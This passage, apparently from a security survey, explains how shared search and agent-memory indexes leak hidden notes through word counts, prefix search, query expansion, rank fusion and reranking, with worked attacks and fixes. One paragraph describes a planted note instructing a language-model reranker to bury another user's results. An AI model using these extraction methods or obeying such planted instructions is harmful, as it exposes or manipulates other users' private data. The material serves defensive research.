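Suppose Alice's note matches an autocomplete search for "ap" only because it contains a string she made up beginning with "ap". The index holds 100 notes. If no other word begins with "ap", her string is the only term in the sum, which is 4.21. If five of Bob's notes contain "apollo", the engine adds 2.91 for that word, raising the sum to 7.12. Alice can compare this with the score of a similar note whose prefix nobody else uses. She can infer from the higher score that a hidden word begins with "ap", even though her note doesn't contain "apollo" and she hasn't searched for it.

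Some text fields have a prefix index, an optional structure that makes autocomplete faster. For these fields, the engine treats the prefix as a word and counts the documents that contain any word beginning with it. Alice's one note and Bob's five give a document frequency of six, so the contribution falls from 4.21 to 2.74. The score moves in the opposite direction but reveals the same fact.

Once Alice has confirmed "ap", she can try each possible third letter and keep the ones that pass. If several hidden words share a beginning, she follows each branch. She uses the older whole-word test to find out whether "apollo" is a complete word or only the start of a longer one. Eventually she has every word in the index, including names, passwords and codes that she could not have guessed.

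### From word sequences to text

A list of words reveals little about who did what, but Büttcher and Clarke had already pointed out that an engine that counts whole phrases could reveal a file one word after another. Elasticsearch and OpenSearch offer a text field type, search-as-you-type, that creates the conditions for this. Developers often choose it for email search and company knowledge bases.

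This field indexes single words and runs of two, three or four consecutive words. The engine treats each run as a word, with its own document frequency, and includes it separately in prefix expansion. An attacker who has recovered the single words can test which pairs occur, then extend those pairs to three words and then to four.

The overlaps between the runs then give the order of the text. Suppose Bob writes "Bob moved the Apollo launch to May". The index contains four runs of four words:

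- bob moved the apollo
- moved the apollo launch
- the apollo launch to
- apollo launch to may

The last three words of each run are the first three of the next, so the runs fit together in only one way. If another hidden note contains "Apollo launch to investors", the chain has two possible endings after "apollo launch to", and the runs alone don't show which one belongs to Bob's sentence. A program can choose the longer or more plausible ending, but it will sometimes join pieces of different documents.

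### The test on Enron emails

Espiritu and Cash tested the attack on Elasticsearch 9.3.3 and OpenSearch 3.6.0. They used emails from Enron, the energy company whose internal mail became a standard research collection after the company collapsed. The permission rule hid every email from the attacker, but she could add her own documents and see their scores.

| Emails | Different words | Different four-word runs | Queries | Minutes |
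|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 19 | 27,024 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 410 | 721 | 560,884 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 2,875 | 13,098 | 5,976,118 | 59.6 |
| 1,000 | 10,179 | 76,809 | 31,820,660 | 361.0 |

At every size, the attack recovered exactly the words and runs in the index. For 1,000 emails, this took about six hours and 31.8 million logical queries, many of which the program bundled into a single request. Recovering the single words took the first 39 minutes. The time and number of queries depend on how many different words and runs there are. Because emails repeat one another, ten times as many emails needed only about five times as many queries at the largest step.

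The perfect result applies only to the runs. Rebuilding the emails was a preliminary experiment, and Espiritu and Cash give examples from the ten-email collection without measuring how much of the text was recovered correctly. The process loses capital letters and the boundaries between emails, and a long proposal for a gas deal seems to have been split in two. Most of the passages are still easy to follow, and one contains a login name, a password and the network addresses of an internet connection.

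The researchers didn't use a language model to improve the text because the Enron emails are public, so a model might have been trained on them and reproduced them from memory instead of inferring them. An attacker would have no reason to avoid using one, and a model would probably be good at choosing between two possible endings.

### How favourable the conditions were

Espiritu and Cash describe their result as a best case, and several of the conditions it depends on would be hard to find together in an agent memory system.

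The index had a single shard, and nobody else changed it during the attack. In a busy system, another user may store a note between the two searches Alice is comparing, which can change the counts enough to reverse her answer. If noise makes her wrongly rule out "a" as a first letter, she misses every word that begins with it. STRESS showed that attackers can deal with shards and noise on a live service, but only when testing for complete words, and nobody has yet published a letter-by-letter attack on a live service.

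Alice also had to see the scores, because in a plain autocomplete search the expanded words change the scores of all her results by the same factor, without changing their order. Espiritu and Cash note that the order can change only when a query combines several prefix searches. A service that returns a ranked list without scores would therefore block the basic version of the new attack, but not the older test with two complete words.

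The need to write so many documents to the index is a real obstacle for an attacker. The attack on 1,000 emails added about 1.9 million documents, or 1,900 per email, which an operator would very likely notice. According to Elastic, Elasticsearch users under document-level security also can't update documents, although the attacker in the experiment could still add new ones.

The interface also matters, because the attacker in the experiment could send any type of query the engine supports, including autocomplete searches and a lower-level query that specifies which words must stand next to each other. Most people who talk to an agent can't send either of these. Espiritu and Cash leave open whether the text can be rebuilt through an application that offers only a few fixed kinds of search.

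Rate limits protect large collections much better than small ones. At ten queries a minute with no bundling, the attack would take about six years on 1,000 emails but less than two days on one. A small team's memory index, with a few dozen short notes, is closer to the second case.

In the experiment, an attacker with prefix searches and visible scores could combine enough yes-or-no answers about words to recover the text. This undermines a common reason for ignoring the leak, that it only confirms or rules out words the attacker already knows. However, the experiment doesn't imply that users of shared agent memory can routinely read one another's notes.

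### How the vendors responded

Espiritu and Cash reported their findings to Elastic, OpenSearch and PostgreSQL on January 25, 2026, and proposed to wait 90 days before publishing. All three replied by February 9. Elastic indicated that it considered the vulnerabilities a low priority at the time, and the other two sent basic acknowledgements.

Elastic's rating is consistent with its documentation, which has long treated the leak as a known limitation. Elastic already stated in its version 7.10 manual that access rules don't affect the scoring statistics, and a recent preview of the page keeps both that statement and the warning about hidden documents.

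Elastic has closed some routes that reveal the same information more directly. When document-level security is on, the engine ignores requests for suggested words, blocks search profiling, and returns nothing from the function that lists indexed terms. Autocomplete searches still work, and their scores depend on the hidden terms that the listing function withholds.

Elastic has fixed bugs that revealed less than the scoring leak does. Intruder, a vulnerability database, lists a low-severity flaw in Elasticsearch versions before 6.8.13 and 7.9.2 that let certain complex searches disclose that a hidden document existed. Vulners, another database, lists a similar medium-severity flaw in searches across several clusters, which affected versions before 6.8.15 and 7.11.2. Elastic could fix these flaws without changing how ranking works. The scoring leak comes from the normal use of shared word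 counts, so operators who keep several tenants' memories in one Elasticsearch index can't rely on a routine update to remove it.

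## How query expansion carries private content into another user's search

To exploit shared word counts, Alice has to put the word she is curious about into her query. Some memory systems add words to her query automatically, taking them from the first results. If those results came from everyone's notes, a name from Bob's private notes can end up in Alice's query. She never sees the added name, but it changes the order of her own notes in her search results.

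### How the expansion works

Queries and documents often use different words for the same thing, and a short query gives a search engine few words to match. Pseudo-relevance feedback (PRF) addresses this by treating the top results of a first search, often 10 or 20, as if the user had marked them as relevant. It adds words or names that occur in many of those results to the query, then searches again.

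In agent memory, PRF can help with questions that depend on two linked facts. One note might record that Maria leads Apollo, and another that Apollo has moved to Denver. A search for "Maria" finds only the first note, but adding "Apollo" from that note to the query also retrieves the second.

A permission filter at the end of this process removes Bob's notes from the results of the second search. By then the system has already used the notes to rewrite Alice's query, so the remaining documents are still ranked by the rewritten query.

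### Alice's search in Engram

Deng, an independent researcher, built Engram to compare embedding models. (Weaviate's *Engram*, a memory server, is a different product.) Most of Deng's 2026 paper covers that comparison, but an appendix reports a security audit of Engram's search and storage code. Deng looked for places where one user's private notes could affect another user, and found two in query expansion.

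The Apollo and Beta example comes from the test case for the first leak. All four of Alice's notes contain the word "notes", and Bob's 20 have the form "notes Apollo Apollo item 1". When Alice searches for "notes", the first pass returns mostly Bob's notes. Engram takes "Apollo" from them and searches again for "notes apollo". The permission filter then removes Bob's notes, but Alice's Apollo note has moved up one place. If Bob's notes mention Beta instead, her Beta note rises.

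The added word doesn't need much weight to do this. By the BM25 formula given earlier, "apollo" has an IDF of only 0.15 in this index, because 21 of the 24 notes contain it. "Notes" occurs in all 24, so its IDF is even lower, at 0.02. If Alice's notes are of average length, her Apollo note scores 0.17 in the second search and her other three score 0.02.

Query expansion adds the word "Apollo" from Bob's notes to Alice's query, so her own Apollo note ranks higher. This is the opposite of the word-count leak, where Bob's notes lowered its rank by making the word common.

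Engram counts how many of the first-pass results mention each name, and adds the most frequently mentioned name to the query only if it appears in enough of them. Deng recommends a threshold of six of the top 20 results, or 30%. This dominance gate is meant to keep results accurate. When Deng lowered the threshold to 20% in a synthetic test that also used a reranker, the share of single-fact questions with the right note ranked first fell by about 47 percentage points, because the system added names that had little to do with the question.

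The gate also determines how much Bob has to write before Alice's results change:

| Bob's hidden notes | Top-20 results that mention Apollo | Query used for the final results |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | notes |
| 4 with "Apollo" | 5 | notes |
| 5 with "Apollo" | 6 | notes apollo |
| 20 with "Apollo" | At least 16 | notes apollo |
| 20 with "Beta" | At most 1 | notes beta |

Without Bob, the first pass finds only Alice's four notes. Apollo and Beta appear once each, far below the threshold of six results. Five Apollo notes from Bob are enough to reach it because Alice's Apollo note is the sixth. In some of Deng's experiments, the system uses the top 10 results instead, which lowers the threshold to three results, or two notes from Bob.

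Alice can make the test more sensitive by storing more notes of her own. If five of her notes mention Apollo, the gate requires only one more, so a single hidden note can change the order. In a large index, "notes" would match thousands of documents and Bob's might not reach the top 20, so she would need a narrower query, such as the name of a client he works with.

### What Alice can learn without guessing the word

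PRF can also reveal which name other people associate with a topic. Suppose Alice wants to know which company her employer plans to buy. She stores ten notes, each containing only the name of one possible target, and searches for "acquisition". None of her notes contains that word, so a keyword search should return nothing. But if six notes she can't see discuss the acquisition and mention Northwind, the system expands the query to "acquisition northwind" and returns her Northwind note.

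With a word-count attack, Alice could learn that "northwind" occurs in hidden notes, but not that it occurs alongside "acquisition". She would also have to test each name separately, whereas here one search covers all ten. Deng didn't test this version of the attack, though it follows from the steps of the expansion. The result would be less clear in a system that also searches by embedding, because that search returns the nearest notes even if they share no words with the query. Alice would then have to look for a change in the order of the results.

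Any interface that displays the rewritten query would reveal the name. Timing might also reveal something, since the second search runs only when a name passes the gate. But Deng found that turning expansion on didn't slow Engram's median search, which took 40.1 milliseconds with expansion and 40.9 without. The second search mostly reread data already in memory.

### The fix and how Deng tested it

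Deng's fix applies the permission filter to the first-pass results before Engram looks for names in them. In the example, only Alice's four notes remain, so no name reaches the threshold and her query stays "notes". An auditor with permission to read everyone's notes still gets expansions based on all of them, which invariance allows.

The fix comes with seven tests, which check that Alice's search results stay in the same order under four versions of Bob's notes, that none of his notes reach the expansion step, and that nothing changes for auditors or for systems without access control. Four of the tests failed on the old code, and all seven passed with the fix.

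The fix may leave a smaller leak, because it filters the first-pass list after the search has filled it. Suppose eight of Alice's notes mention Apollo, enough to trigger the expansion by themselves. If Bob's notes take all 20 places in the first pass, the filter leaves nothing to expand from, and her query stays as she typed it. A test in which Alice has only four notes can't detect this, because four are too few to trigger an expansion.

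Deng clearly demonstrated the original leak, but on a very small scale. Deng wrote the system, the attack, the fix and the tests, and all the notes are synthetic. Expansion is off by default in Engram, which Deng describes as single-tenant by design. The tests show that hidden notes can change the order of search results, but Deng didn't measure how often this would happen in a busy store with real queries.

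### The rarity gate

The second leak is in another check that Engram applies to names before adding them. A name that appears in most of the index is a poor search term, so the system calculates a rarity for each name and drops it if the value is below 0.5:

rarity = 1 − df/N

df and N mean the same as in BM25. Apollo occurs in one of Alice's four notes, so its rarity is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75 and the system keeps the name. Before the fix, Engram counted everyone's notes. If Bob has 50 notes and all of them mention Apollo, the rarity is 1 − 51/54, or about 0.06, and the system drops the name.

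The first fix, which takes names only from notes Alice can read, would not have stopped this leak, because the system would still decide whether to use those names based on counts that include Bob's notes.

Deng wrote seven tests here as well, and three failed on the old code. All three checked the calculated rarity directly. The tests that compared the order of Alice's results passed even though the rarity was wrong, because the first fix was already in place. With Bob's notes gone from the first pass, Apollo appeared in only one result and didn't dominate, so there was no expansion for the rarity gate to block.

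With a different set of notes, the leak would have been visible in the ranking. Suppose Alice has 20 notes that match her query, and ten of them mention Apollo. The name easily passes the dominance gate, and its rarity is exactly 0.5, just enough to qualify. The system expands her query to "notes apollo", which moves her Apollo notes to the top. If Bob then stores a single note that mentions Apollo, the rarity falls to 1 − 11/21, or 0.48. The system drops the name from her query, and her Apollo notes lose their advantage.

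This test works best in a small index. If Alice and Bob share the index with a thousand notes about other things, Apollo's rarity stays close to 1 and one more note makes no difference. But in a small index, the rarity gate can also hide the first leak. With Bob's original 20 notes, Apollo's rarity would be 0.125, and the gate would block the expansion that exposed him. If those 20 notes were among a thousand unrelated ones, the expansion would pass.

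Deng fixed the calculation by counting only notes the user may read, both in df and in N. The gate may not be worth keeping, because in one of Deng's accuracy tests the results were identical with the gate off and with thresholds from 0 to 0.9.

### Weighted words, embeddings and language models

Other forms of PRF have the same weakness if they use an unfiltered first pass. RM3, a standard method in search research, adds several words to the query and gives each a weight. Deng tested a version that takes ten words from the top ten documents. Each word's weight depends on the share of a document it makes up, averaged across the documents. The system then gives the new words, taken together, the same weight as the original query.

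RM3 has no dominance gate, so its response to hidden notes is gradual. "Apollo" makes up two of the five words in each of Bob's notes, a share of 0.4. If one of his notes is in the top ten and no other result mentions Apollo, the word's average share across the ten results is 0.04. With five of his notes, it is 0.2. As long as "Apollo" is among the ten words RM3 adds, each further note increases its effect on Alice's ranking. If she can see scores, she may be able to estimate how many of Bob's notes were in the first-pass results, instead of learning only that they passed a threshold.

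Expansion can also work on embeddings. *Test-time Corpus Feedback* (2025), a survey of such methods, includes the Rocchio method, which adjusts the numbers that represent the query using documents from the first pass. If those documents are Bob's, Alice's query embedding moves towards his subject while its text stays the same, so a developer who inspected the text would see nothing wrong.

*LeakDojo* (2026) reports that query rewriters are now common in systems that supply documents to a language model. Work such as *LLM-Assisted Pseudo-Relevance Feedback* (2026) and *A Systematic Study of Pseudo-Relevance Feedback with LLMs* (2026) combines them with PRF. A rewriter can leak Bob's notes if it reads them before the permission check. It can turn the query "notes" into "Apollo launch notes", or into "rocket schedule", which contains none of Bob's words but still depends on them. Checking the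 rewritten query for copied text would therefore miss some leaks.

An agent that searches several times also uses its first results to write a better query. If it receives only notes that Alice may read, Bob's text can't enter the new query, but his notes can still affect it indirectly if they changed which of her notes the agent saw first.

For agent memory, PRF may not improve accuracy enough to justify the risk. Deng tested it on LongMemEval, a benchmark of 500 questions about long chat histories. Engram's own expansion lowered the share of questions for which the right conversation came first from 81% to 77%. RM3 had little effect overall but lowered that share by 7 points on questions about what the user had said in a single conversation. The ordinary search usually ranked the right conversation near the top already, and the added words pulled in similar but wrong ones. RM3 did help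 on a collection of 57,638 financial documents, where it raised the share of relevant documents in the top 100 from 47% to 51%, though the order of the first ten results got somewhat worse.

### Expansion through a shared graph

Some systems expand the results instead of the query. They keep a graph in which each person, company or project is a node, linked to the documents that mention it. After an ordinary search, they find the names in the top documents, follow the links from those names and add whatever they reach to the language model's input.

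Thornton (2026), in *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG*, tested what happens when the first search checks permissions but the graph traversal does not. Suppose one of Alice's documents mentions a vendor called CloudCorp. The graph links CloudCorp to every document that mentions it, including another company's confidential incident reports. Alice's search can reach those reports in two steps, from her document to the vendor's name and from the name to the reports.

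Thornton built a synthetic collection of 1,000 documents belonging to four tenants and ran 350 ordinary queries as a user from one tenant. Embedding search alone never returned an unauthorised item. With the graph added, 334 of the 350 queries returned at least one, and on average 16 of about 110 items were unauthorised. Unauthorised items appeared in 69.5% of queries on 50,000 Enron emails divided by department, and in 8.5% on company filings to the US financial regulator, where different industries shared fewer names.

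Removing the deliberately shared names from the synthetic documents barely helped. The software that identified names also picked up dates and sums of money, and these connected unrelated tenants. A better embedding model made the problem slightly worse, probably because it found more relevant documents to start from, which mentioned more names.

These are direct leaks, because the other tenant's text goes to the model that answers Alice. Thornton's fix checks permissions on every node the graph search reaches, and it eliminated unauthorised items in all three collections. But the system first follows links without restriction, stops after 100 nodes, and only then removes what the user may not see. Thornton considers this as secure as checking permissions along the way, which is true if the aim is to keep other people's documents out of the results.

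The filter doesn't guarantee invariance. It removes hidden documents from the 100 places without replacing them, so the amount of her own material that Alice receives can depend on how much other tenants have written about CloudCorp. Thornton's tests can't detect this because they count unauthorised items.

Names in Thornton's graph can also connect directly to other names, based on relationships that the software extracts from documents, and these links can reveal more. If Bob writes that Apollo depends on a supplier called Falcon, the system may connect the two. When Alice searches for Apollo, the system follows Bob's link and returns her own note about Falcon. She is allowed to read everything she receives, but she can infer that someone has connected Apollo with Falcon. To prevent this, the system has to record which documents each link came from and follow only links supported by documents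 Alice may read, not just check the documents at either end.

Thornton's fix also removes the name nodes from the results, because they have no owner. This loses useful context, but it is a sensible precaution because each node carries up to three of its relationships, which may come from anyone's documents. *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) found that graph-based systems leaked less of their source documents than ordinary ones but more names and relationships. In one test on health data, an attacker extracted 72.8% of the relationships.

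Some products share the graph on purpose. A single-file memory tool, also called *Engram* but unrelated to Deng's, keeps each agent's observations private but shares the facts and relationships extracted from them. That suits agents working for one person, but if the agents serve different people, a fact from one person's private observations can become shared as soon as the software extracts it.

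### Expansion from the query alone

A system can expand a query without reading anyone's notes. In Query2doc, a method cited in *LLM-Assisted Pseudo-Relevance Feedback*, a language model draws on the query and its general training to write a short passage that might answer the query, and the system adds that passage to the search. A system can also use a fixed list of synonyms or a rewriter with access only to Alice's own conversation. Bob's stored data has no effect on the expansions these methods produce, even if a model's wording varies between runs.

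A general model, however, lacks information about what Apollo means at Alice's company, so it may suggest moon landings when she needs the name of a supplier. Developers might try to fix this by training the model on stored notes, or by building the synonym list from words that often occur together in the index. Either fix would make query expansion depend on hidden documents again, as autocomplete does when it takes its suggestions from a shared index.

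## How candidate lists, rank fusion and reranking leak

A developer can stop the query expansion leaks by switching expansion off, but Engram's ordinary search also leaked. It fetched limited lists of candidates from everyone's notes, ranked them together, merged the ranks and applied the permission filter last. Bob's notes took up places on the lists, which changed the order of Alice's notes and could push them off entirely.

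Deng found that this leak still occurred with query expansion, reranking and the filter for retired memories all switched off. Espiritu and Cash studied two cases with unrelated technical flaws and conclude that post-filtering is inherently brittle when users can send rich queries, though in Engram a one-word search was enough to cause the leak.

### Gaps in the ranks

When a user asked for k results, Engram's keyword and embedding searches each returned their best 5k notes from the whole index, so a request for ten results produced two lists of up to 50 notes. According to Deng's security appendix, Engram merged the lists with RRF, which uses only a note's rank in each list.

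Suppose Alice has three notes, A, B and C, that mention Apollo, and she searches for "apollo". The keyword search ranks A first because it repeats the word, followed by B and C. The embedding search ranks them B, C, A. The rank fusion constant is 60, as in ragwise's *Hybrid Search*, part of the documentation for a search library.

Bob then stores ten short notes that each mention Apollo once. They match the word better than B and C do, but not as well as A. They are mainly about something else, so the embedding search ranks them below all three of Alice's notes.

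| Alice's note | Embedding rank | Keyword rank without Bob | Score without Bob | Keyword rank with Bob | Score with Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 0.0323 | 1 | 0.0323 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 0.0325 | 12 | 0.0303 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 0.0320 | 13 | 0.0298 |

The filter removes Bob's notes at the end, but B keeps its score from twelfth place. Alice now sees A first instead of B and can infer that other people have written about Apollo.

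Two of Bob's notes would have been enough to put A ahead of B. With only one, B falls to third place in the keyword list and ties with A, since each is then first in one list and third in the other. The number needed also depends on how the two lists are weighted. Lyzr's *hybrid search* describes an agent memory service that gives embedding ranks 70% of the weight and keyword ranks 30%. If those weights multiply the two fractions in the RRF formula, Bob needs four notes to change the order.

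This test works in some cases where word counts reveal nothing. A change in IDF can't reorder the results of a single-word search, but gaps in the ranks can, because they affect some of Alice's notes more than others.

Hidden notes can change the order even when they push all of Alice's notes down by the same number of places. Suppose note X is first in one list and 14th in the other, while note Y is seventh in both. X leads by 0.02991 to 0.02985. If 20 of Bob's notes then take the top 20 places in both lists, X drops to 21st and 34th, Y drops to 27th in both, and Y leads by 0.022989 to 0.022984. Y moves ahead because X's advantage in the first list shrinks from 0.00147 to 0.00085, while its disadvantage in the second shrinks by slightly less.

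If Alice can see the merged scores, she can work out the ranks that produced them. B's new score is 0.030282 to six decimal places, which only the combination of ranks 1 and 12 produces. B is therefore 12th in one of the lists, with 11 notes ahead of it. At most two of those notes can be Alice's own, so at least nine must be hidden from her.

### When Alice's notes fall off the list

Limiting the number of candidates creates a second leak. If Bob has 50 notes that outrank all of Alice's in both lists, a request for ten results fetches only his. The filter then removes them, and Alice gets nothing even though her notes match. Deng describes this as the worst case and calls it a denial of recall.

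This is also a reliability problem because it can happen without an attacker. Bob might import a year of Apollo meeting minutes, and Alice's agent would then behave as if she had never mentioned the project. A developer who sees the empty result may look for a fault in Alice's data and find none.

Asking for fewer results makes the effect easier to trigger. With k set to 1, Engram fetches five notes from each list, so five hidden notes can be enough to empty Alice's results. If the interface lets her choose k, she can also estimate how many hidden notes rank above one of hers:

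1. She writes a note that matches "apollo" weakly but better than anything else she has stored.

2. She asks for one result, then two, then three, so that each list grows from 5 notes to 10 to 15.

3. If her note first appears when she asks for three, it ranks between 11th and 15th in whichever list places it higher. Between 10 and 14 hidden notes are therefore ahead of it in that list.

Most people who talk to an agent can't choose k directly, because the developer sets it. The agent may still vary it, for example by fetching more notes for a broad question than for a narrow one.

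A note can also drop off one list and stay on the other. RRF favours documents that appear in both lists, according to ragwise, so a note that was near the top of both loses about half its score when it drops off one. This loss happens all at once when a single hidden note takes the last place on a list, whereas a gap in the ranks lowers the score gradually.

Limits like this are common because merging and reranking every match would be slow. The service that Lyzr describes first compares shortened embeddings of 256 numbers and keeps 200 candidates, then reranks those with the full 768 numbers. In a shared index with a permission filter at the end, 200 hidden memories could fill that shortlist. A larger shortlist makes the leak harder to trigger but doesn't remove it.

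A minimum score can have a similar effect. CEMS, another memory system for agents, drops results below a relevance threshold after fusion, according to its *search pipeline* documentation. If a system applies such a threshold to RRF scores that count hidden notes, Bob can push Alice's notes below it. In the example, a threshold of 0.031 would keep all three of Alice's notes before Bob adds his ten notes, but only note A afterward.

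### What Engram's fix leaves open

Before merging the two lists, Deng's fix removes the notes Alice isn't allowed to read and renumbers the rest. B moves from twelfth back to second place in the keyword list, which restores its score to 0.0325 and puts it first again in the merged list. Users who are allowed to read every note still get rankings based on the complete lists.

The tests compare Alice's results with and without Bob's notes, which are either unrelated to hers or overlap with her Apollo or Beta note. With the fix, the order and the merged scores match exactly in all three cases. In another test, Bob's notes do change the results when access control is off, so the matches can't be explained by his notes having no effect.

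Deng marks the leak as closed. But as described, the fix filters the lists after the system has fetched a limited number of notes from the whole index, so it restores the ranks only of those notes that made it onto the lists. The table shows what this means for the earlier example if Alice asks for ten results and each list therefore holds 50 notes:

| Bob's notes between A and B | B's place in the keyword search | First result before the fix | First result after the fix |
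|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | B | B |
| 1 | 3 | A and B tie | B |
| 2 | 4 | A | B |
| 10 | 12 | A | B |
| 48 | 50 | A | B |
| 49 | 51, so off the list | A | A |

The fix works for B with 48 hidden notes, but with 49, B isn't on the keyword list when the filter runs, so renumbering can't restore it. B then scores only 1/61, or 0.0164, from its first place in the embedding list, while A still scores 0.0323. If Alice asks for only two results, each list holds ten notes, and Bob's original ten are enough to put A first despite the fix.

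The fix also doesn't prevent the worst case, in which Bob's notes fill both lists. The filter removes them earlier than before, but Alice still gets no results. A test can detect this only if Bob has enough matching notes to fill at least one list.

Deng recognised the crowding problem in Engram's duplicate check, which runs when a user saves a note. The fix for that check also increases the number of candidates from 5 to 32, so that other people's notes are less likely to crowd out the user's own. The description of the search fix doesn't mention a similar increase. Even with one, Bob could fill the lists by adding more notes. To remove his influence, the system has to check permissions before it shortens the lists.

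The front page of the *Engram* repository lists the search code, the tests and the design notes, but doesn't describe the access-control fixes or show whether the current code fetches more candidates than the paper describes. This gap therefore remains unconfirmed in the code.

### Why using only ranks doesn't remove the word-count leak

The fix also leaves BM25's word counts calculated over everyone's notes. These counts still affect the merged ranking, although Deng considers them harmless because fusion uses only ranks. Renumbering keeps the keyword order that the counts produced, and RRF uses that order to merge the results.

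In the earlier search for "apollo beta", one hidden note containing the word "apollo" moved Alice's Beta note ahead of her Apollo note in the keyword list. Suppose the embedding search ranks another of Alice's notes, which contains neither word, first, her Apollo note second and her Beta note third.

| Bob's hidden notes | Apollo note: keyword and embedding ranks | Apollo note's score | Beta note: keyword and embedding ranks | Beta note's score |
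|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 and 2 | 0.032522 | 2 and 3 | 0.032002 |
| 1 with "apollo" | 2 and 2 | 0.032258 | 1 and 3 | 0.032266 |

These are the ranks after the filter removes Bob's note and renumbers the rest. The first result still changes from Apollo to Beta. This follows from the BM25 and RRF formulas and has not been tested on Engram, but it means Deng's argument does not hold in general.

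The embedding ranks may outweigh a change in the keyword order, so a few tests could pass even if the method is unsafe.

### What happens if fusion uses scores

Deng's paper describes fusion both as RRF and as a weighted sum of embedding similarity and rescaled BM25 scores. The *Engram* front page doesn't show which one the code uses.

Some of the experiments change the vector weight, which the paper describes as the balance between keyword and embedding search. This suggests a weighted sum of scores, but a system can also weight ranks, as Lyzr does. The difference matters because a weighted sum may involve rescaling the scores, which creates a leak of its own.

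The system rescales a set of scores by subtracting the lowest score from each and dividing by the difference between the highest and lowest. One of Bob's notes can change that difference. Suppose Alice has three notes, P, Q and R, and the merged score is 70% rescaled BM25 and 30% embedding similarity, matching Engram's default vector weight of 0.3. Bob has one note with a BM25 score of 22. To isolate the effect of rescaling, assume his note doesn't change the BM25 scores of Alice's notes.

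| Alice's note | BM25 score | Embedding similarity | Merged score without Bob | Merged score with Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6 | 0.4 | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| Q | 4 | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| R | 2 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Without Bob, the BM25 scores run from 2 to 6, so P gets 1 after rescaling and Q gets 0.5. With Bob, they run from 2 to 22, so P gets 0.2 and Q gets 0.1. P's lead is now too small to outweigh Q's higher embedding similarity, so Q moves into first place.

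Filtering before the rescaling stops Bob's score from stretching the range, but word counts from the whole index would still affect the gaps between Alice's scores. Deng warns that any future version that uses raw BM25 scores would need another audit, and Engram already needs one if it uses the weighted sum.

Recency scores can leak in the same way. AIM scales a memory's recency between the oldest and newest candidates, which is safe there because the system removes other people's private memories first. In a post-filtered system, the same calculation would make Alice's scores depend on when Bob last wrote something. Lyzr's recency formula avoids this because the term it adds, 0.25 × exp(−age/120 seconds), depends only on the memory's own age.

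### Reranking by shared names

Engram has an optional reranker, off by default, that favours notes with names in common. It was designed for questions that need two linked facts, where one of the notes may not resemble the question at all. The reranker takes the top candidates after fusion, 20 of them in some of Deng's experiments, and links any two that mention the same person, company or other named thing. It then adds a boost to each note below first place:

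boost = the smaller of α × (links of this note / most links of any note) and (top score − this note's score − ε)

Deng recommends an α of 0.05. The second term is a cap, and ε is a tiny number that keeps every boosted note just below the first one. Before the fix, the reranker worked on everyone's notes, so Bob's notes could affect the boost by sharing names with Alice's notes, giving hers more links, or by having many links among themselves, raising the number that all link counts are divided by.

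In the second case, Bob's notes don't need to have anything in common with Alice's. Suppose Alice's three notes score 0.80, 0.70 and 0.69. The third shares one name with the first and a different name with the second, so it has two links and the others have one each. Without Bob's notes, the third gets the full boost of 0.05 and the second gets half, which puts the third ahead by 0.740 to 0.725.

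Bob then adds 15 notes about a company that Alice has never mentioned. Each is linked to the other 14, so Alice's two links now count as 2/14 instead of 2/2. The third note's boost falls to 0.007 and the second's to 0.004. The second note moves back ahead of the third, by 0.704 to 0.697.

In Deng's tests, 15 of Bob's documents reached the reranker, but Alice's rankings and scores stayed the same. Deng attributes this to the cap, which may have had so much effect because RRF scores are small. With two lists, a score can't exceed 2/61, or 0.033, so an α of 0.05 is larger than any possible score. In the first example, A, B and C were within 0.0006 of one another, while a single link in a pool of 20 adds at least 0.0026 before the cap. Any link would therefore lift either of the lower two notes to the cap, where extra links make no difference. If the sort preserves the order of ties, the notes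 stay where they were.

But the cap protects only the first note in the pool. If that note is Bob's, the boost can swap Alice's best and second-best notes before the filter removes Bob's notes. This can happen when her second-best note shares a name with Bob's notes and her best note doesn't. Deng also expected the leak to become visible in the scores with a slightly larger α or more links between notes.

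Deng found the problem by directly testing which notes entered the reranker. The fix removes hidden notes before the system selects the reranker's pool, so they no longer take up places in it or add links. All eight tests passed afterwards. But the pool still comes from the original candidate lists, so a note that Bob's notes had already pushed off both lists can't reach the reranker.

Accuracy may not be a reason to keep the reranker. In one of Deng's synthetic tests, the right note appeared in the top ten for 59.6% of questions without the reranker and 57.0% with it.

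### Language models that rerank the whole list

Mistral AI's *Retrieval*, part of the documentation for a search toolkit, lists a language model, a cross-encoder and rank fusion as the three options for a reranker. They differ in how much one document can affect another's score.

A cross-encoder is a model that reads the query together with one document and scores the document's relevance. If it scores every pair separately, Bob's notes can't change the scores of Alice's notes. They can still push her notes out of the candidate pool, so she may lose results, but her remaining notes keep their relative order. The same is true of a language model that receives one note at a time.

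Developers can also put the whole list in one prompt and ask the model to sort it, which takes fewer calls and lets the model compare notes directly. If the list includes Bob's notes, they can affect how the model orders Alice's. Five detailed Apollo notes from Bob might lead the model to treat Alice's short Apollo note as redundant, or to treat Apollo as the likely subject of a vague query. This reasoning is based on how such rerankers work, not on an experiment that measured how large or predictable the effect is.

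The effect would probably be harder to exploit than a gap in the ranks. A language model can return different orders for the same list, so Alice might have to repeat her search many times to distinguish Bob's influence from chance. A change could also be hard to interpret, because no fixed rule connects a hidden note's content to the position of one of her notes.

If the notes don't fit into one prompt and the system sorts them in batches, Bob's notes can also change which of Alice's notes the model compares with each other. They give the model more text to read too, which can slow the search. Language-model reranking is optional in CEMS, so a developer could avoid these effects by leaving it off, but the earlier stages would still need to exclude hidden notes.

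Bob can also influence this kind of reranker on purpose by writing a note that tells the model to put everything about Beta last. If the model follows the instruction, Alice's Beta notes drop to the bottom of her results. The permission filter then removes Bob's note, so she can't see why they dropped.

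## What a shared embedding index leaks when memories are searched and stored

Most of the leaks so far come from keyword search or from combining several rankings. A developer could drop both and search memories by embedding alone. This is safe if the system compares Alice's query with every note she may read and with no others. But large systems usually search an approximate index built from everyone's embeddings, so Bob's notes can affect which of Alice's notes the search finds. The index can also leak when the system saves a note. In Engram, this produced a clear yes-or-no signal about hidden notes.

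### Why exact search is safe

Embedding search commonly ranks notes by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction:

sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

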